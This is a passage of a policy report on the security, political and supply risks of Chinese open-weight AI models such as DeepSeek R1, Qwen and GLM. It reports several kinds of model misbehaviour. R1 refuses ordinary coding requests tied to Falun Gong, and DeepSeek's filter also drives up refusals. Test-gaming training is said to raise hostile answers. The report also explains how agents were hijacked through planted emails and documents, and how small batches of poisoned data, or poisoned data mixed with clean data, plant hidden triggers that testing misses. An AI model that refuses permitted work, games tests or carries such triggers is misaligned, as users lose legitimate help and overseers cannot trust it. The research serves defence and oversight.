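| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek's 86% for R1 is close to CAISI's 94% for the updated version, considering that the two tests used different questions and jailbreaks. Qwen2.5 resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4o, so Chinese origin can't explain R1's poor result. The cause is probably something in how DeepSeek trained R1. The weakness looks careless rather than deliberate, because it would be odd for DeepSeek to plant it and then publish the test results.

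The filter checks each user's message against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. With the filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than any American model in the table, but it also refused often. Even on the plain questions, refusals rose from under 6% to 27%. DeepSeek advises anyone who runs the weights to add a similar filter and has published the instructions it gives V3. Someone who downloads R1 and skips this step gets a much less safe product than DeepSeek's app.

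### Newer models

The 12-to-1 hijacking figure is for one model from the spring of 2025, but people still apply it to DeepSeek's models in general, as CNAS (2026) did in June 2026. Newer Chinese models can resist hijacking much better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI first worked out which attack suited each situation best, as a real attacker would, and then hid the attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents.

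CAISI then used a program to write new attacks and improve them through trial and error. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. The attacks covered only one malicious task and one delivery method, so they are weaker evidence than the public attacks. CAISI also tested the American models with their developers' external safeguards switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 as a customer would run the downloaded model with nothing added.

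GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective public jailbreak technique. But Anthropic's own simple techniques usually got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Developers can train a model to resist published attacks, but preparing it for new ones is much harder, so a good record against public attacks should give a bank only limited reassurance.

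GLM-5.2's results are still encouraging because, if a Chinese company can make its model far harder to hijack, the weakness in DeepSeek's models was probably a matter of priorities. There is less evidence about other new releases. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covered only ability and cost, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on the model's hacking ability.

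### Political slant

Alibaba's Qwen treats subjects such as Tiananmen Square as off limits, according to research reported in CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. Users who get a refusal know to look elsewhere, but they may not notice when a fluent answer repeats the official line, which is now the more common problem. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of political questions. DeepSeek's latest model refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead.

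The models' political slant varies. When Ozerov asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited the United Nations and human rights organisations. Chinese models leaned further towards Beijing when he asked in Chinese than in English, and generally leaned less when he told them they were working for a company in the United States.

CAISI found a similar difference between languages in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. In Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, about the same share as for R1-0528. The figure was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set, so these scores aren't comparable with those from September.

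American models also gave answers more favourable to China when answering in Chinese, though the difference was smaller. Part of the slant may therefore come from the Chinese-language text that all these models learn from, much of which censors had already screened. The rest is easier to attribute to Chinese developers and the rules they work under. Other developers' models can also have a slant. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares DeepSeek with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, though American law does not require Grok to have a slant.

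The figures above don't show a steady rise in alignment with the Communist Party, although both CNAS and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* state that it is deepening with every new Chinese model. Kimi K2 Thinking was only level with a DeepSeek model from months earlier, even in Chinese. R1, the oldest Chinese model on Ozerov's chart, appears at the most pro-China end, ahead of Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

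For a government, slant in routine work is probably a bigger concern than answers to questions about Tiananmen. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, use official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China, even when the task doesn't call for them. A ministry that uses a model to draft background notes could circulate such wording without anyone having chosen it. Just Security also reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found R1 distorting facts about the Baltic states. Because the slant changes with the language, tests run in English in Washington may miss problems that an official in Tallinn will see when using another language.

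Further training can reduce the slant. Ozerov found that some altered versions of Qwen leaned less towards China, though the original attitudes sometimes came through. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, but the new model said the Chinese state had held them in "internment-type facilities" (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). CTGT compared answers to 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one about something else. It tested only one pair of models and can't explain why the censorship didn't carry over.

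### Insecure code on sensitive subjects

Censorship would be a much more serious problem if it also made a model worse at work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike tested for this in the full version of R1, which it ran from the raw weights. It wrote 50 programming tasks that required some care with security, such as handling a database or encrypting data, and paired each task with 121 different descriptions of who or what the code was for. One description mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, and others mentioned a cybersecurity company or an organisation run by Uyghurs. None of these details was relevant to the task. R1 answered every prompt five times, giving 250 answers per description.

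R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time with no trigger words and 27.2% of the time for the control system in Tibet. In 250 answers, that is 68 with vulnerable code, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. CrowdStrike describes the increase as almost 50%, though it is actually 43%. References to Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, also made the code significantly less secure.

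In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. R1 built a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but the site did not check who was logged in, so any visitor could open the administrators' page and see the members' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The flaws were milder in a website for a football fan club.

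R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Its written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran only the model's weights, with no outside filter that could have blocked the request, so R1 must have learned the refusal in training.

CrowdStrike's evidence for the refusals is stronger than for the insecure code. Another language model judged the code, and a person who checked 85 of its scores found that it was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time. The 9% error rate is about as large as the eight-point difference for Tibet, although errors would create a difference only if they were more common for some wordings than for others. Testing 121 wordings and reporting one of the largest effects also tends to overstate that effect. However, chance is unlikely to explain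 the overall pattern, because the worst results mostly involved subjects that Beijing treats as sensitive.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that the insecure code may be a side effect of political censorship. Training R1 to give politically acceptable answers may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative things, which made it behave worse in general when a prompt contained them. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

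A saboteur would also normally want a stronger, more reliable effect, since nearly three-quarters of the answers for Tibet passed. Nothing in CrowdStrike's results favors sabotage over an innocent explanation, although a weak effect might be easier to deny. The cause makes little difference to a Tibetan or Uyghur group in Munich, because Chinese state hackers already target such groups and the model would give them the worst code.

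The same bias appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. But when CTGT tested whether censorship carries over, it found that it did not. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote that derivatives carry the original model's training and behaviour into other products, but these two cases suggest that some do and some don't. What carries over probably depends on which of the original model's answers the developer uses for training. A buyer can find out what a particular product has inherited only by testing it.

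### How a backdoor gets in

Training adjusts a model's weights until its output resembles the training examples. If a few examples always pair an odd phrase with a certain behaviour, the model can learn that connection. The phrase rarely appears in the rest of the training text, so little there contradicts it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever it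 saw a trigger phrase. A hundred were too few, but 250 worked even in the largest models, which had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

One person could put 250 poisoned pages on the web, where American developers also collect training text. A Chinese developer that wanted to plant a backdoor could do so far more easily, since it controls the whole training process and could add as many poisoned examples as it liked. Souly and colleagues also tested the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They trained a small Llama model to refuse such requests normally but comply when the prompt contained the trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

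These experiments are far from producing a useful weapon. Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, and a saboteur would want something subtler, such as a particular flaw in code written for one kind of customer. Kimi K3 is also more than 200 times the size of the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison it.

A firm that trains a downloaded model further on its own documents may weaken a backdoor without removing it. In Souly and colleagues' tests, more training on clean data weakened backdoors slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had been planted.

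Adding clean data to poisoned training data can make the poisoning work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German but carried faint statistical traces of the instruction. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never did so for other names.

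A simplified version of their explanation takes two numbers. Suppose that the model's tendency to answer in German is

$$g = a \cdot \text{task} + b \cdot \text{trigger}$$

where "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for a list of numbers and "trigger" is 1 if it mentions Michael. Every poisoned example has both, so those examples show only that $a + b$ is high. Clarke and colleagues suggest that training then favours a high $a$, which ties the German to number lists and leaves ordinary conversation unaffected. The clean examples are number lists with neither Michael nor German, so they push $a$ down towards zero. To fit both sets of examples, the model needs a high $b$, and from then on Michael's name alone is enough.

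The same thing happened with worse behaviour. Training a model only on examples of gaming tests, each paired with an instruction that invited it to do so, had almost no effect on its wider behaviour. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the share of harmful or hostile answers rose from about 7% to 16% under that instruction and stayed the same under a normal one. An inspector who checks a suspicious batch of data by training a test model on it alone could therefore pass it as harmless.

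These results are not evidence that Alibaba released Qwen with a backdoor. The researchers used Qwen because it was a convenient small model, and Google's Gemma also learned to answer Michael in German. They mixed the clean and poisoned data in one round of training, so they did not show that a customer's own clean data would activate a backdoor already in a downloaded model.

### Searching for one

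An ordinary test finds a backdoor only if the tester happens to use the trigger. If a fraction $p$ of all the prompts that a tester might write contain it, the chance of using it at least once in $n$ prompts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, a test with a million prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it. Testing similar phrases doesn't help much either, because the model usually behaved normally when Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger. CrowdStrike could find R1's problem because anyone could guess which subjects might cause it, but an attacker could choose a random string of characters as the trigger.

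Researchers could avoid the guessing by inspecting the training data, but Chinese developers seldom publish it. Inspection can also miss problems, since Clarke and colleagues' number lists would have looked innocent to any reader. Researchers can also search inside a model for unusual patterns of activity. Open weights make this easier, because anyone can run as many tests as they like on an unchanging file without the developer knowing. These methods work best when researchers already have some idea of what the trigger or the harm might be.

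No existing method can certify that a model is free of backdoors, and a test can rule out only the kinds it is able to detect. Just Security lists backdoors among the things that a government standard could measure, but this is true only of backdoors that somebody has already found. The House Homeland Security Committee seems to accept that testing has this limit, since it warns that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

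No public evidence confirms a deliberate backdoor in any released Chinese model. Albergotti wrote in July 2026 that officials' fear of one "has never been established with any solid evidence", and the House committee warned four months later about what tests might miss. The committee also received classified briefings, so governments may know more than they have published.

The lack of a known backdoor is only mildly reassuring, because backdoors are so hard to find. Developers' incentives are a little more reassuring. A developer can't take back the evidence once it publishes a model, and a single confirmed backdoor could drive away most of its foreign customers. A state might still accept that risk to use a backdoor against a few important targets, especially if nobody else would ever type the trigger.

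### On one's own computers

A firm that runs the weights itself keeps its data away from the developer, but this doesn't change what the model learned in training. A private copy of R1 is as easy to hijack as the one CAISI tested, still refuses to write code for Falun Gong, and would still contain any backdoor. It also lacks the filter that made DeepSeek's own service much more resistant to jailbreaks.

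Renting the model from a large American cloud company may not bring extra checks. Microsoft announced it had tested R1 before offering it, but its documentation now states that models it does not sell directly, including the open-weight Chinese ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", according to Just Security.

How much damage a fault can do depends on what the model can access. A model that summarises contracts on a machine with no internet connection might write a bad summary, but it can't send the contract to anyone. An agent with access to email, passwords and a command line could do everything that CAISI's hijacked agents did. A firm can limit this access and have a person approve payments without first working out whether a weakness is accidental or deliberate.

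Checking code before use also helps in either case. Even with no political words in the prompt, R1 wrote vulnerable code about one time in five, so a firm that worried only about sensitive subjects would miss most of the flaws. Political slant is harder to contain through review, because the reviewer has to know the subject well enough to notice what is wrong or missing in a summary.

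## Data collection, state links and dependence on Chinese suppliers

A flaw in the weights affects everyone who runs the model. Other risks come from the company behind it, which might hand customers' data to the Chinese state, change its terms or stop supplying new versions. Customers of a hosted service are far more exposed to these risks than people who run their own copies.

### What DeepSeek's services collect

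Suppose someone at the Rotterdam accountancy firm opens an account in DeepSeek's app and pastes in a client's contract. Under the privacy policy DeepSeek (2026) updated in February, the company collects that text along with account details, location data, IP address and device identifiers. It gathers and stores all this directly in China. It can use the data to train its models, and it normally keeps what users type for as long as they have an account. It may also share the data with police and other public authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary. In early 2025, the company's list of collected data also included keystrokes, uploaded files and proof of identity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*.

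Much of this would be familiar to users of American chatbots. The differences are where the data is stored and who can demand it there. DeepSeek has not always been clear about the location. In May 2024, it told users that it kept their data in China (DeepSeek, 2024). The December 2024 version of its privacy policy, in force when the app launched in Europe, gave no location, according to Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. The company acknowledged its servers in China again in February 2025.

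Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, also thinks some European regulators invoked the wrong rule when they objected that DeepSeek transfers personal data to China without the safeguards EU law requires. Those safeguards apply when a company subject to EU law passes data to someone abroad, whereas DeepSeek collects it directly from users. DeepSeek must still keep the data secure and have a lawful reason for using it. European users can opt out of having their data used for training, but Christakis doubts that regulators can easily check whether DeepSeek complies.

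If a software company builds a contract-review tool on DeepSeek's programming interface, DeepSeek's computers process whatever the tool's customers type. The *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026) require the software company to tell those customers how it handles their personal information, and state that DeepSeek's own privacy policy does not cover them. Accountants who use the tool would therefore depend on the software company to tell them that their contracts go to China.

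Data can also leak without any government demanding it. In January 2025, the security company Wiz Research found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. Christakis reports that it contained more than a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys.

Evidence that DeepSeek passed data to other organisations is mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had found code linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, in DeepSeek's account creation and login process. The code shows a technical connection, but not what data passed through it. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, cites another security company's finding of undisclosed transmissions to "Chinese state-linked entities". Stronger evidence comes from South Korea. According to Christakis, DeepSeek acknowledged failures, suspended its service and blocked transfers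 to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology after the country's privacy regulator intervened. The case shows that a single regulator can change where data goes, but not that the Chinese state received the data, because Volcano Engine is the cloud business of ByteDance, a private company.

Other Chinese services raise the same issue. Under Moonshot AI's *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026), a Beijing company handles users' data under Chinese data laws. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, plans to offer a "no data retention" option on its hosted service, according to *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (Yan, 2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. That would leave less data for anyone to demand later, but requests would still pass through Z.ai's computers, and customers abroad would have little means of checking that the company had deleted them.

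### What the National Intelligence Law requires

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with" the intelligence agencies in line with the law, according to a translation quoted at a Canadian parliamentary committee and published by openparliament.ca. Article 10 allows the agencies to use the necessary means to carry out intelligence work "domestically and abroad".

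Some readers think China's intelligence law covers every Chinese person and company in the world. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, treats the law as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal foreign secrets. CNA, an American research organisation, reads China's security laws together and concludes that companies must assist with state-directed intelligence work. It adds that Beijing can in some cases hold people liable for what they do outside China.

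The law can also be read more narrowly. Article 10 covers where the agencies may work, while Article 7, which contains the duty to help them, does not mention foreign territory. Article 7's reference to the law could also mean that an agency needs some other legal basis for a particular demand. But the exact wording may matter little in practice. According to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, the law partly codified existing practice, which suggests that the security services expected cooperation before 2017 too. CSIS argues that Chinese authorities can access DeepSeek's data without the legal process that a country under the rule of law would require.

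The dispute over China's legal reach abroad hardly matters for DeepSeek's own service, because the company and its servers are in China. It would matter more for a Chinese company's data centre in Frankfurt. With downloaded weights, the company has no customer data to hand over. An order to tamper with the model could work only if it came before publication or affected a later version that the customer also installed.

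The law allows the state to ask for data, but this doesn't prove that it has done so. Several governments have restricted DeepSeek without such proof. The United States, for example, ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems in October 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

### A local copy does not send data to China

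A Chinese model running on a firm's own computers does not by itself send data to China, because it can generate answers without contacting its developer. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that Airbnb told congressional investigators it ran customised Qwen models for customer support on computers in the United States.

The software around the weights needs more care. The official R1 download required users to let it run its own code, which the security company HiddenLayer said should always prompt caution. Another company, Protect AI, found no vulnerabilities in R1's official weights, according to Christakis, but it did find versions altered by other people that could run any code they contained as soon as someone loaded them. Such code could copy files or send data anywhere, and its author need not be Chinese. By April 2025, Protect AI had flagged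 about 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, Fedasiuk notes. A firm can reduce this risk by downloading from the original developer, choosing file formats that hold only numbers and blocking the machine's internet access.

### Links to the state and the military

The best public evidence of military interest in these models is a set of Chinese procurement notices. Two committees of the US House of Representatives examined them for a joint report, which House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced on 20 November. IANS describes five of them:

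| Date | What the military sought |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Z.ai's GLM models for a military office network |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system, able to support work with Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a network without internet access, to develop software and AI agents |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records and assist with clinical decisions |
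| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

These notices show only what the military hoped to acquire, and the committees identified no actual operation that involved DeepSeek. The notices also do not show that the developers helped, because the Chinese military can download published weights like anyone else. The plan to run four companies' models on an isolated network would not require any of those companies to take part.

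In June 2025, an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official said this support went "above and beyond open-source access", according to Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls*. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reports that the official also said DeepSeek shares user data with Beijing's surveillance apparatus.

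Many outlets carried these claims, but they all came from the same interview. TVB News' *US official* (2025) reports that military procurement records mention DeepSeek more than 150 times, which outsiders could in principle check. Like the later notices, these mentions are evidence of demand for the model. The more serious claims, about active help and shared user data, rest on the official's word.

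The House committees' main new claim is that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes cyber espionage and intercepting communications. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Z.ai, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have come to discuss an ordinary purchase, to ask for help with hacking or for some other reason. Unlike the procurement notices, this claim is hard for outsiders to check.

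By contrast, Z.ai's place on the US Commerce Department's Entity List is public record. The listing restricts American exports to the company but does not stop Americans from downloading its models.

State financial support for Chinese AI developers is better documented than state control of their operations. The House Homeland Security Committee says that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses. OpenAI went further in a 2025 submission to the US government, calling DeepSeek "state-controlled". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* notes that OpenAI did not mention the threat free models pose to its own business. A state investor may influence a company without directing its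 daily work, and the published evidence doesn't show how often Beijing does either.

### How dependence builds

Dependence usually starts when a company picks a Chinese model because it is cheap and good enough. Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, have all done this. The three used such models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer.

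The low prices may not all come from subsidies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company sets its prices to recover its costs within ten months, according to leaked notes cited in Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* ("Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them for free", 2026). If so, DeepSeek's customers may be benefiting from an efficient supplier. If developers are instead sustaining heavy losses, as the House committee describes, that would imply sharper price rises later.

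The company then builds the model into its products. Staff write instructions that suit it, test how it handles unusual cases and perhaps train it further on the company's data. This work makes the model more useful but harder to replace.

At that point, the supplier can change its terms. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs said that Chinese developers could start charging cloud platforms to host their open-weight models, as reported by Dina (2026), in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*. Several had already begun to tighten their licences. Huxiu compares the terms:

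| Model | Terms for commercial users in 2026 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | Written permission for any commercial use |
| MiniMax M3 | Separate licence if the product earns more than $20 million a year |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for companies that sell access to models, if group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | Separate agreement for companies that sell model access or AI assistants for coding and office work, if group revenue exceeds $50 million a year |
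| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Permission for the same two kinds of business, whatever their revenue |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B | Standard Apache 2.0 licence, without these limits |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash | Standard MIT licence, without these limits |

Most users would notice no difference under these licence terms. K3's licence exempts internal use, and a company like Airbnb, which uses a model to answer its own customers, isn't selling access to it. The terms mainly target cloud companies. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services, according to people familiar with the early talks. If the cloud companies agree, they may pass the cost on to customers. Alibaba's clause on coding assistants could also affect companies such as Anysphere, whose products compete with Alibaba's.

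Licences can also exclude whole countries. The licence for MiniMax's video model H3 excludes the United States, the EU, Britain and South Korea, though organisations there can apply for permission. MiniMax attributes the American exclusion to a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios and the others to unsettled regulation. The restriction affects users in these places whether or not the Chinese government had any part in it.

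Beijing could impose broader limits. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including open ones (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. Moonshot and Z.ai have since published the weights of K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro, so any restrictions have not yet stopped major releases.

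Changes can affect users of hosted services much sooner. Under its terms, DeepSeek can alter, suspend or end its programming interface, and it does not promise to keep it available in any particular country. On 13 August 2026, it raised V4-Pro's peak price from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens. It published new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence the same day, so customers who disliked the price could run the model themselves or look for another host. Supply can also run short without any political decision. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

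Allied governments that worry about losing access to AI models also have to consider American suppliers. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its most advanced Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to The Straits Times. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. A bank in Warsaw that ran Qwen on its own computers could have kept using it throughout.

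### What switching costs

Whether a supplier can exploit its customers depends on how much it would cost them to leave. Suppose that switching costs a firm a one-off amount $S$, that staying costs $d$ more per year than using a rival, and that the firm expects to need the product for $T$ more years. Leaving out other differences between the products, switching saves money when

$$d \times T > S$$

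If a firm would have to spend €60,000 to switch suppliers and plans three years ahead, its current supplier can charge up to €20,000 a year more than a rival before the firm has a financial reason to leave.

How much work it takes to switch models depends heavily on how a firm uses its current one. A firm that sends simple questions to a model through a marketplace may only have to change a setting and repeat its tests. A firm that has trained a model on its own documents has to repeat that training, because changes to one model's weights don't generally carry over to a different model. The House Homeland Security Committee says replacing derivatives can take months of work.

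A firm with its own copy can also stay on the old version. Those weights keep working after the supplier withdraws, so the supplier can only charge for what a newer version adds. That may be very little for summarising contracts, but it could be a great deal for defending a network against attackers who use the latest models. The firm would also miss the developer's later improvements in resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking. Other companies can train the old weights further, but they would have to pay for the work and might lack the original developer's data.

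### How far the Huawei comparison holds

The House committees see a precedent in Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that their equipment directly threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

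The early part of that story fits Chinese AI models quite well. Each buyer saves money now, while the harm to security comes later and may fall on someone else. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Smalley, expects companies and utilities to keep choosing the lower initial price. Governments may also find it easier to act before thousands of products depend on a model.

The comparison is weaker on the cost of removal, and the $5 billion is a poor guide to what replacing AI models would cost. Replacing Huawei equipment meant buying new hardware and sending crews to install it, while a company that replaces Qwen with another open-weight model can usually keep its servers and pay mainly for staff time and testing. Smalley reports the committees' warning that removing Chinese models could take several years and cost taxpayers billions. Months of work per product could add up to billions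 across an economy, but the total depends on how many products contain the models and how heavily their makers have customised them.

However, models are harder to find than telecoms equipment, which a carrier can locate by inspecting its masts. A hospital may not know that its software contains a renamed derivative of Qwen, so tracing models could become a large part of the cost.

The risk of a supplier interfering after the sale also differs between DeepSeek's hosted service and a private copy of its weights. Telecoms networks carry live traffic and often rely on the manufacturer for updates and repairs. The hosted service is similar, because DeepSeek handles every request and can change the service at any time. DeepSeek has no such access to a private copy. A government that treated the two as the same risk could force firms to replace private copies at considerable cost without reducing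 the flow of data to China.

CSIS argues that many American allies privately recognised the risks of DeepSeek's app, as they had with Huawei, but feared Beijing's anger if they acted publicly. A government can set rules for its own offices without waiting for others, but it would then face any retaliation alone. Joint action would make it harder for Beijing to single out one country.

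## Bans and restrictions on use: what each kind can reach

Italy acted against DeepSeek ten days after R1 came out, and other governments soon followed. The best-known rules apply only to DeepSeek, not to Qwen, Kimi or GLM, and several cover only its app. How much a rule can prevent depends largely on where it applies, because a government has far more control over its own laptops than over a model file that someone has downloaded to a private computer.

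### Where a restriction can act

| Where it acts | Legal instrument | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government devices | Orders to public bodies, such as Australia's 2025 direction | Officials using the app or website on work devices | Personal phones, and other companies' products with the model inside |
| Government contractors | Procurement law, such as section 1532 of the US defence act for 2026 | Contractors using the model on government work | The same contractors' other work, and derivatives nobody has traced |
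| Critical infrastructure | Cybersecurity law, such as the Czech warning of 2025 | Operators connecting the service to essential systems without dealing with the risk | Models hidden in suppliers' software |
| Consumer apps | Data protection law, such as Italy's order | New downloads from app stores, if the stores or the developer comply | Apps already installed, and the same model from another host |
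| Cloud hosting | Controls on foreign technology, such as the US Commerce Department's powers | Domestic cloud companies renting out the model | Foreign hosts and private copies |
| Publication or download of weights | A general ban on use, which Washington has discussed | Use by firms that obey the law | Existing copies, attackers and everyone abroad |

The rules at the top of the table apply to few people but are fairly easy to enforce. A general ban would apply to a whole country, and to enforce it officials would have to look for copies of the models on private computers.

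Device rules often name applications, which makes them easy to follow but leaves gaps. The Virginia governor's *EO 46* required state employees to delete DeepSeek's app, and any other application the company had made, from government devices by 12 February 2025. It also barred everyone from using these applications on the state's wireless networks. An employee could still have used Alibaba's Qwen app, and probably an American program running on DeepSeek's weights.

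### The early bans

| Government | Date | Who has to act | Does it cover local copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | DeepSeek, for data on people in Italy | No |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Public bodies and critical infrastructure operators | Unclear, as the main concern was data sent abroad |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Federal government bodies | Probably |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Government offices, and DeepSeek for its app | No for the app; unclear for government offices |
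| Germany (Berlin) | 27 June 2025 | Apple and Google, for the app | No |
| Czech Republic | 9 July 2025 | Public administration and operators of essential systems | The cybersecurity agency's warning exempts them if they cannot contact DeepSeek |

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and why. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority therefore ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, but people in Italy could still download R1 and run it on their own computers.

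Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires platforms to review such reports but lets them decide what to do. The commissioner based the report on the EU's rules for sending data abroad, which Christakis thinks are the wrong rules to apply to DeepSeek.

South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers because of its data collection and the risk of leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Separately, the privacy regulator's intervention halted new downloads of DeepSeek's app from mid-February to late April, though existing users could keep using it. A regulator can pressure a company this way if the company wants to stay in the market, but it has no such leverage over someone who has already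 downloaded the weights.

Australia's direction covers DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" on government systems, so an official who wanted to run R1 on an isolated server would probably need an exemption. The Czech warning covers DeepSeek's services and programming interface but exempts its open models when they run locally and cannot contact the company's servers. The Czech approach fits the evidence on data collection better, while the Australian one also guards against faults in the weights.

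### The American procurement rules

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further with its order to civilian agencies, which became public in October 2026. The order rests on a 2018 law that lets the government exclude risky suppliers from its purchases. Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove their products, as well as "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order does not cover national security systems. An agency with a compelling reason, such as a mission-critical function, can request an exception within 60 days. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, decides whether to grant it.

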